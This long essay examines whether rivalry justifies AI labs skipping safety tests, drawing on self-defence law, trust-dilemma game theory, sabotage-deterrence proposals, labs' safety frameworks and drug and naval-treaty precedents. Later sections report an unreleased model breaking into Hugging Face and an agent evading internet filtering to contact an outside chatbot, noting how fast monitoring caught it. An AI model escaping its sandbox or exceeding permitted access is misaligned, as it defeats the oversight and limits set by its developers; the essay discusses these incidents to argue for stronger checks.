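The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), lets states act earlier than the usual reading of Webster does. He requires a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: an evident intention to do harm, preparations active enough to make that intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. His example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops near the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. He rejects wars fought only because a neighbour is growing stronger.

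The Bush administration went much further in its National Security Strategy of 2002, which Ferzan quotes. It wanted to adapt "the concept of imminent threat to the capabilities and objectives of today's adversaries", arguing that weapons of mass destruction can arrive without warning. It invaded Iraq the following March. When searchers found no such weapons, Bush said the war was still justified, because Saddam Hussein would have been a danger if he had acquired them. Ferzan replies that this reasoning would let a state attack an enemy that doesn't yet have the means to attack. She quotes the philosopher David Luban's warning that preventive war doctrines make war "too ordinary", because ordinary policy choices, such as which weapons to develop or where to station troops, become grounds for it.

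The argument returned in June 2025, when Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and the United States joined in nine days later. The American government told the Security Council it was acting in collective self-defence. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need, but American intelligence agencies had judged that it was not building a bomb. Some defenders said the strikes were part of a conflict already under way, since Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argued that even a broad reading of imminence did not cover Israel's attack. He said there was little evidence that Iran had committed itself to using a nuclear weapon against Israel once it had one, and that force was not the only option left.

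Iran is probably the closest precedent for an attack on an AI project, because the dispute was about a capacity that its owner had not yet decided to use. Each standard would require something different of Rival B before another state could attack its data centres:

| Standard | What Rival B would have to do first |
|---|---|
| Article 51, read literally | Begin an armed attack |
| *Caroline* formula, usual reading | Be about to attack, for example by using AI to disable another country's nuclear forces |
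| *Caroline* formula, Oakley's reading | Create a danger that only immediate force can stop |
| Ferzan | Commit an act of aggression, which may come before the final attack |
| Walzer | Show that it means to dominate others, prepare to do so, and leave no safe time to wait |
| US strategy of 2002 | Be hostile and be developing a dangerous capacity |

Training a powerful model would satisfy only the 2002 standard, and perhaps Oakley's if nothing milder could stop the danger. The 2002 standard would also let China attack American data centres as soon as it judged the United States hostile.

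### How one side's precaution confirms the other's fear

This is Ferzan's main objection to looser standards. If a possible threat is enough, India and Pakistan may each attack the other, and nobody can say which of them is the defender. The same problem affects racing, even though a racer attacks nobody:

1. Lab A fears that Rival B will take a decisive lead, and concludes that it may skip its safety test.
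2. Rival B sees a competitor speeding up and accepting more danger in order to do so. It now has more reason to fear Lab A's lead than it had before.
3. If such a fear permits Lab A to skip a test, it permits Rival B to do the same. Rival B's evidence is better, because Lab A really has sped up.
4. Rival B skips its test. Lab A takes this as proof that it was right about Rival B, and its own next test looks even harder to afford.

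This sequence can happen without anyone wanting domination. The mistake comes in the last step, where Lab A treats Rival B's response to Lab A's own conduct as evidence of Rival B's character.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose Lab A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Rival B wants to dominate. A rival that wants to dominate will skip tests whatever Lab A does. A rival that is merely nervous has a 20 per cent chance of skipping them if Lab A is careful, and a 90 per cent chance if Lab A has skipped its own. If Lab A has been careful and sees Rival B skip a test, the chance that Rival B wants to dominate rises from 30 to about 68 per cent. If Lab A has already skipped a test, the same observation raises it only to about 32 per cent. Lab A has then learned almost nothing, but it may feel that its fears have come true. By racing, it has also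 lost its best way of finding out what Rival B is like.

The sequence requires only mutual fear, even if one side's fear is better justified. A defender of Lab A could argue that only Lab A's fear is a good reason to act if its country is a democracy and Rival B's is a dictatorship, but Rival B will act on its own view. American developers have also given China grounds for fear. Amodei wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

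Steinhoff would not find it absurd for both sides to be permitted to fight, because he thinks each party may fight the other in some emergencies. That seems tolerable when the two parties bear the harm themselves, but most of the harm from an AI race falls on people outside it.

### Why the assumptions behind racing count against it

The case for racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, assumes that it would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed enough to know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but argue that they are reasons not to race, because three dangers follow from them.

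Racing to build superintelligence could lead to war. If superintelligence could cancel out a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have a strong reason to attack the data centres and chip factories of whoever was about to build it. A racing state could avoid attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not detect the project, or expected to win themselves. But rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and the buildings and electricity involved would make the project hard to hide. If rivals expected to win, the race would be close and leave no time for safety.

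Another danger is that a state could lose control of its own AI. Improvement fast enough to make a lead decisive would also leave very little time to work out how to control the system, and a system that could defeat any army would endanger the state that built it.

The last danger is that a democracy that won the race might not remain one, because the few people who controlled the superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

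Two of Lab A's claims are in tension. It says that it cannot wait because leads compound quickly, and that its untested model adds only a 1-in-100 risk. If progress is fast enough to make Rival B's lead decisive, the risk is probably higher than 1 in 100, but if progress is slow enough for that figure to be credible, Lab A can probably catch up later. This does not refute Lab A's position, because there may be a middle speed at which a lead lasts and the risk stays moderate. Lab A would have to show that progress will happen at about that speed.

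Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do so. Each side needs little trust with these payoffs, because holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other side will do the same exceeds 1 in 9.

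The result depends on how bad it is to be the only one who held back. If permanent domination makes that outcome worth −10 instead of 0, the necessary chance that Rival B also holds back rises to about 58 per cent. Someone with that fear of Rival B needs much stronger assurances, though still not certainty.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a state might race despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or have the United States at its mercy. A state that puts its own survival first counts these outcomes as equally bad, so it chooses the lower risk and builds the superintelligence.

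An agreement with inspections would reverse that choice if it cut the 20 per cent risk to below 10. Holding back would also be better if the whole 20 per cent is a risk of domination and domination is less than half as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb programme, judged domination less bad than extinction when his colleagues considered whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote his remark that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind.

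### When only one side holds back

In a trust dilemma, the side that holds back alone gets the worst result, which also supports the racers' most serious objection. For example, President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this only in 1992.

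The United States lost little by its restraint, because it still had nuclear weapons and Soviet biological weapons never gave the USSR a decisive lead. A country that fell decisively behind in AI would, by definition, have nothing to fall back on. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on promises from Rival B's government, but a much weaker one against testing, since a lab that spends six months on a safety test is still competing.

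Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because training a superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that look different from those used for ordinary civilian AI. They concede that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. States also resist inspections that might reveal other military secrets, which is a major reason arms control is rare.

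### Threatening sabotage

If Rival B might cheat, its opponents could threaten to sabotage its project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a scheme of this kind called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks had proposed earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. States would warn each other that they will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for sole control of superintelligence. They would begin with limited interference and increase it if the project continued. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

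Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, this scheme relies on stopping the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can do this because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, most labs have poor security and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the aggression and that the threat of sabotage is a defence against it. On Ferzan's account, building up strength is not aggression by itself. But a state that had handed its AI research over to machines, announced that it wanted lasting military superiority and refused all inspection would come close to posing what Walzer calls a sufficient threat, while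 a company that merely had the best product would not.

Against a project of that kind, sabotage is easier to justify than racing, because it targets the source of the danger, whereas skipping safety tests to go faster endangers everyone. Starting with limited measures also fits Steinhoff's requirement to use milder means against threats that are not imminent.

The practical objections are more serious:

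- **Speed.** David Abecassis argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years.
- **Vague limits.** Critics say that nobody has defined what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vagueness can deter too, since no country has tested exactly which cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response.
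- **False alarms.** Rehman and his colleagues fear attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but attribute the danger to any race for superintelligence.

Their answer about false alarms is the least satisfying. A declared policy of sabotage could make leaders quicker to act on bad information, and the country they sabotage may have nuclear weapons. If an act of sabotage had a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a war that killed 100 million people, the expected death toll would be 100,000. Katzke and Futerman treat the same temptation to attack as a reason not to race at all.

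The United States could also pose this threat to its rivals. The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, so an American company might be the first to cross the line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a country's allies would have cause for alarm, because they would also be in danger if it lost control of a superintelligence.

Lab A cannot lawfully sabotage a rival, but its government could threaten to. If that threat would hold Rival B back, Lab A has an alternative to skipping its safety test. If Rival B's government makes the same threat, a lab that drops its safety tests to get ahead gives that government a reason to carry out the sabotage.

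## Conditions that could replace imminence

Hendrycks and Khoja's sabotage scheme lets governments act long before an attack is imminent, but only after a trigger they have announced, and with measures that start small. Lawmakers could impose similar conditions on a developer that wants to take extra risks because of a rival. A judge who finds that an attack is about to happen can infer that the danger is probably real, that the attacker has started something and that there is little time to try anything else. Without imminence, somebody has to check each point separately, so lawmakers would need several conditions.

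### Five conditions and their jobs

| Condition | Job of the imminence requirement that it takes over |
|---|---|
| Outsiders have checked the evidence | Filtering out false alarms |
| The rival has crossed a line that somebody drew in advance | Separating aggression from mere capacity |
| Acting now is the last effective chance | Showing that later alternatives will not work |
| The step is no riskier than it needs to be | Showing that no milder alternative would work today |
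| The permission expires unless somebody renews it | Ending the permission when the danger ends |

Outside checks can remove many false alarms. If the chance that all four assumptions behind racing are true is 24 per cent, an illustrative figure, then about 24 of every 100 developers who make Lab A's claim would be right. Reviewers who approve nine in ten true claims and mistakenly approve one in ten false ones would approve about 22 true claims and 8 false ones, so an approved claim would have a 74 per cent chance of being true. Requiring approval from a second, equally accurate team that made its mistakes independently would raise this to about 96 per cent. But if both teams rely on data that Lab A chose, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

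The reviewers would also have to check the risk that Lab A itself creates, because developers can misjudge their own models. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

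OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes arrangements with four outside organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Similar assessments at Lab A would help to check its figure of 1 in 100, but not its claim about where Rival B will be in three years, because they would cover Lab A's own models.

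The trigger should be an action that Rival B could choose not to take. Rival B can't stop Lab A from making pessimistic forecasts, but it has a reason for restraint if it knows which action would trigger a response. The trigger also has to be set in advance, or Lab A could define it to fit whatever Rival B was already doing. Such a trigger also eases the symmetry problem, in which each side's precautions confirm the other's fears, because two labs that fear each other have no grounds for acting against each other if neither has taken the triggering action.

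The last-chance test and the requirement to take the mildest effective step could work much as they do elsewhere, if someone other than Lab A applies them. An expiry condition is easier to overlook, because permission to act against an imminent threat ends automatically when the threat does. When a man with a knife drops it and runs, his victim loses the right to shoot him. A rival's lead that is three years away has no such moment, so permission to act against it would need an end date or a list of events that end it.

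None of the five conditions concerns pressure on the will, which matters only for an excuse. But people have less need for that excuse if they write the rule while calm, because nobody has to invent a policy while frightened.

### A drug law and a naval treaty

American drug law already lets officials act on a danger that may never arise. Under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the health secretary can declare that an emergency, or a significant potential for one, justifies the use of unapproved medical products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may then authorise a product if it is reasonable to believe the product may work, its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. The agency must review each authorisation periodically and can revoke it.

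In April 2013 the health secretary declared H7N9, a bird flu that was killing people in China but had not reached the United States, a potential emergency. The FDA authorised a diagnostic test within days. Weak evidence of danger was enough because a test kit can do little harm. For Covid-19 vaccines, which millions of healthy people would take, the agency wanted large trials with a median follow-up of two months.

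This law covers four of the five conditions but has no trigger that depends on anyone's conduct, because a virus does not respond to warnings. Patients can also refuse an emergency drug, whereas the people Lab A endangers can't refuse its model.

A treaty between rivals did include such a trigger. In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed in London to build no battleship above 35,000 tons. Because Japan had walked out of the talks, the treaty contained an "escalator clause". If a country outside the treaty built a larger ship, a member could exceed the limit as far as its security required, but it first had to tell the other members exactly what it intended and why, and consult them on keeping the departure small.

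In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building such ships, and Japan refused to say. The three governments invoked the clause at the end of March, and in June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Japan had begun the *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, the previous November.

The three governments acted on Japan's refusal to answer, which was weaker evidence than a photograph of the hull but much stronger than a forecast of Japanese intentions. They also replaced the old limit with a new one. For AI, this suggests that refusing inspection could count as crossing the line, at least when other evidence points the same way. But the stakes were lower, because loosening the limits on battleships mostly cost taxpayers money and did not expose the whole world to a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe.

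### How three developers treat a rival's conduct

Leading AI developers publish frameworks describing the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Several of these frameworks make an allowance for competitors.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* under which it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework leaves such decisions to the company's leadership, which can approve or reject an internal safety group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.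 Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause.

The critics have a point about who decides, but the trigger is stricter than Lab A would like. It requires a release, so a forecast that Rival B will be ahead in three years would not count. The limit on overall risk makes good sense for misuse, because once criminals can get help with a biological weapon from one unguarded model, a second may add little danger. It makes less sense for accidents, because each untested model adds its own chance of going wrong. A developer that applied the misuse standard to accidents could wrongly conclude that its model added almost no risk.

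Anthropic once had no exception of this sort. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the company's commitment to pause if it could not meet those safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its reason: if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

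Anthropic's condition is a forecast of what would happen if the company stopped, and it can apply even if no rival has done anything. When the policy changed, *Time* reported that Anthropic still promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until a rival acts, whereas Anthropic promises a delay only if it believes it is leading. A developer in Lab A's position, which fears it is about to fall behind, would not have to delay under Anthropic's terms.

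Anthropic makes these judgements itself, though outsiders have gained some influence. The company publishes reports on the risks of its models. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request external reviews of those reports and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends some safeguards for the whole industry because they do little to protect society unless every relevant developer uses them. It adds that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures, so a rival's inaction alone could be enough for the company not to adopt them.

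| Developer | What can loosen its caution | Rival's act or forecast? | Who judges | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Act | OpenAI's leaders, with oversight by a board committee | Public acknowledgement, no meaningful rise in overall risk, better safeguards than the rival's |
| Anthropic (from February 2026) | Its leaders think that it is not ahead, or that the risk is not significant | Mostly its own assessment and a forecast | Anthropic's leaders; a trust can request outside review | Safety efforts at least equal to competitors', published risk reports |
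| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | Failure to act | Google DeepMind and Google's internal councils | None specific to this situation |

OpenAI's text comes closest to the five conditions, but it lacks an outside judge and an end date, so an adjustment could outlast the release that prompted it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. On 30 November it proposed shared limits that would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves the exact thresholds open. A shared rule would make clauses about rivals less necessary, because each company would know what its competitors had to do.

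### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

AI developers in a race often treat any delay as unacceptable. OpenAI tested that belief when it stopped one of its own training runs. On 20 September 2026, one of its AI agents was working on a training task that was supposed to have no access to the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese article about OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, a person began to look into it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after two and a half hours.

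OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, eleven days after the incident. The full pause may have lasted less than eleven days, because OpenAI stopped the affected run first and only "subsequently" paused the rest, according to its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). Condon (2026) dates the decision to on or just after 25 September in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

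OpenAI had written down why it thought the training was safe. Its argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption proved false, it was clear that the argument had failed. Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system further by attacking it. So the pause had something like a trigger and an end point, although OpenAI was the judge of both. A week into the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

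OpenAI says that the pause hurt it competitively, but it gave no figure and was arguing for rules that would also bind its competitors. More is known about an earlier slowdown. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That overhead continues after the delay ends.

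OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered such a pause unnecessary because its own safeguards prevented the behaviour in question. OpenAI's leaders evidently did not think that eleven days could decide the race, even against a close competitor that kept going.

The eleven-day pause doesn't show that Lab A could stop for six months. Eleven days is about a sixteenth of Lab A's test and, if America leads China by four to eight months, between 5 and 9 per cent of that lead. A company can probably absorb a short pause by moving staff to other work, but this gets harder as the months pass. The pause is good evidence against a developer's claim that it can't stop for a fortnight to fix a known fault, but much weaker evidence about Lab A.

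### Lab A under the five conditions

As the example stands, Lab A meets none of the five conditions. No outsider has checked its forecast or its estimate of 1 in 100. Rival B has not crossed any line. Lab A has not tried the alternatives, including the two-month test, so it cannot show that this is its last chance or that its step is the mildest one that would work. Nothing in its argument would stop it from skipping the next test too.

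Better evidence alone would not be enough to replace imminence. Suppose reviewers with access to both companies establish that Rival B's internal models are five months ahead, and that the gap is growing because AI now does most of Rival B's research. Lab A would then have good reason for its fear. But Rival B may be ahead because it is better at its work, and Lab A's government could still restrict chips or negotiate.

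In a revised case, several governments agreed two years earlier on a public rule that no developer may let AI systems design their successors without human researchers, and that each must admit inspectors. Lab A has complied, but Rival B has broken the first part of the rule and turned the inspectors away. Rival B could not use the same conditions to justify acting against Lab A, because it can see what Lab A is doing.

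The example also assumes that Lab A has no alternatives left. Its government has tightened export controls and offered a mutual pause, which Rival B's government refused. Talks on sharing information about AI dangers and coordinating on safety have failed. Lab A has bought all the chips it can get, and the reviewers estimate that after four more months nobody will be able to close the gap. A real lab would have to show that it had tried existing channels, such as the agreement to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety that Condon reports Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made in September 2026.

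Lab A must still choose the least dangerous effective step. Suppose Rival B's existing lead has a 60 per cent chance of becoming decisive, and Rival B has a 50 per cent chance of using a decisive lead disastrously, so the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. Suppose also that the risks from Lab A's model are five times those in the original example, because a model that can speed up its own successors is more dangerous to run untested.

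| Option | Added chance of catastrophe | Cut in the chance of disaster from Rival B | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full six-month test first | None | None | None |
| Two-month test, then use inside the lab while testing continues | 1 percentage point | 3 percentage points | 2 points lower |
| No test | 5 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points | 1.4 points higher |

Only the middle option passes, and errors in the reviewers' estimates could erase its advantage. If they have overstated the benefit by a factor of two, the step still reduces the total risk by half a point. If the risk the step creates is also double their estimate, it increases the total by half a point. With so many lives at stake, whoever decides should probably demand a wider margin.

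Finally, the permission covers one model for 90 days and ends early if Rival B admits inspectors. The remaining four months of tests continue past the 90 days, and Lab A must shut the model down if they find a serious fault. A public authority grants the permission, preferably one accountable to other countries as well as Lab A's, since most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

The disaster that Lab A fears could still be two years away, so a Canadian court that applied *Latimer* would reject its plea. The plea meets the substitute conditions, but only for a shortened test and restricted use under supervision, which is far from what Lab A first wanted to do.

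### Too slow, or too easy to game

Reviewers and officials could finish before a racer's window closes if they do the slow work in advance. Reviewers can already be inside the companies, and governments can agree on the line years earlier. With its standards already in place, the FDA took three weeks in 2020 to decide on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, including a public meeting of outside advisers. A three-week review would fit easily into Lab A's four months, and Lab A could keep testing while it waited.

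OpenAI's pause supports this. Software and staff noticed the problem in 18 minutes, and most of the two and a half hours were spent deciding what to do and doing it. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A procedure can still be too slow if the window lasts only days, but progress that fast would also make an untested model extremely dangerous.

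The worry about gaming is harder to answer. A company that writes its own conditions can rewrite them, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July of that year. Some changes were small or added oversight, but the February one removed the commitment that would have burdened the company most. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called a change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was relying on arguments that seemed reasonable to the company itself.

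Conditions set in law would be harder to rewrite, especially if a change could not apply to a decision already under way. Lab A should not choose or pay its reviewers, and they should be free to publish an unfavourable finding. OpenAI can redact its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. This may be necessary to protect secrets, but it also gives the company some control over unfavourable findings.

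Officials can bend a procedure too. In March 2020, after President Trump had promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19, the FDA authorised it for emergency use on thin evidence. It revoked the authorisation eleven weeks later, when trials had shown no benefit. Some patients had taken the drug for nothing, but the review could still correct the mistake because the harm from a bad drug builds up patient by patient. An AI catastrophe might leave no time to revoke a permission, so one for Lab A would have to rely much more on checks made before the model runs.
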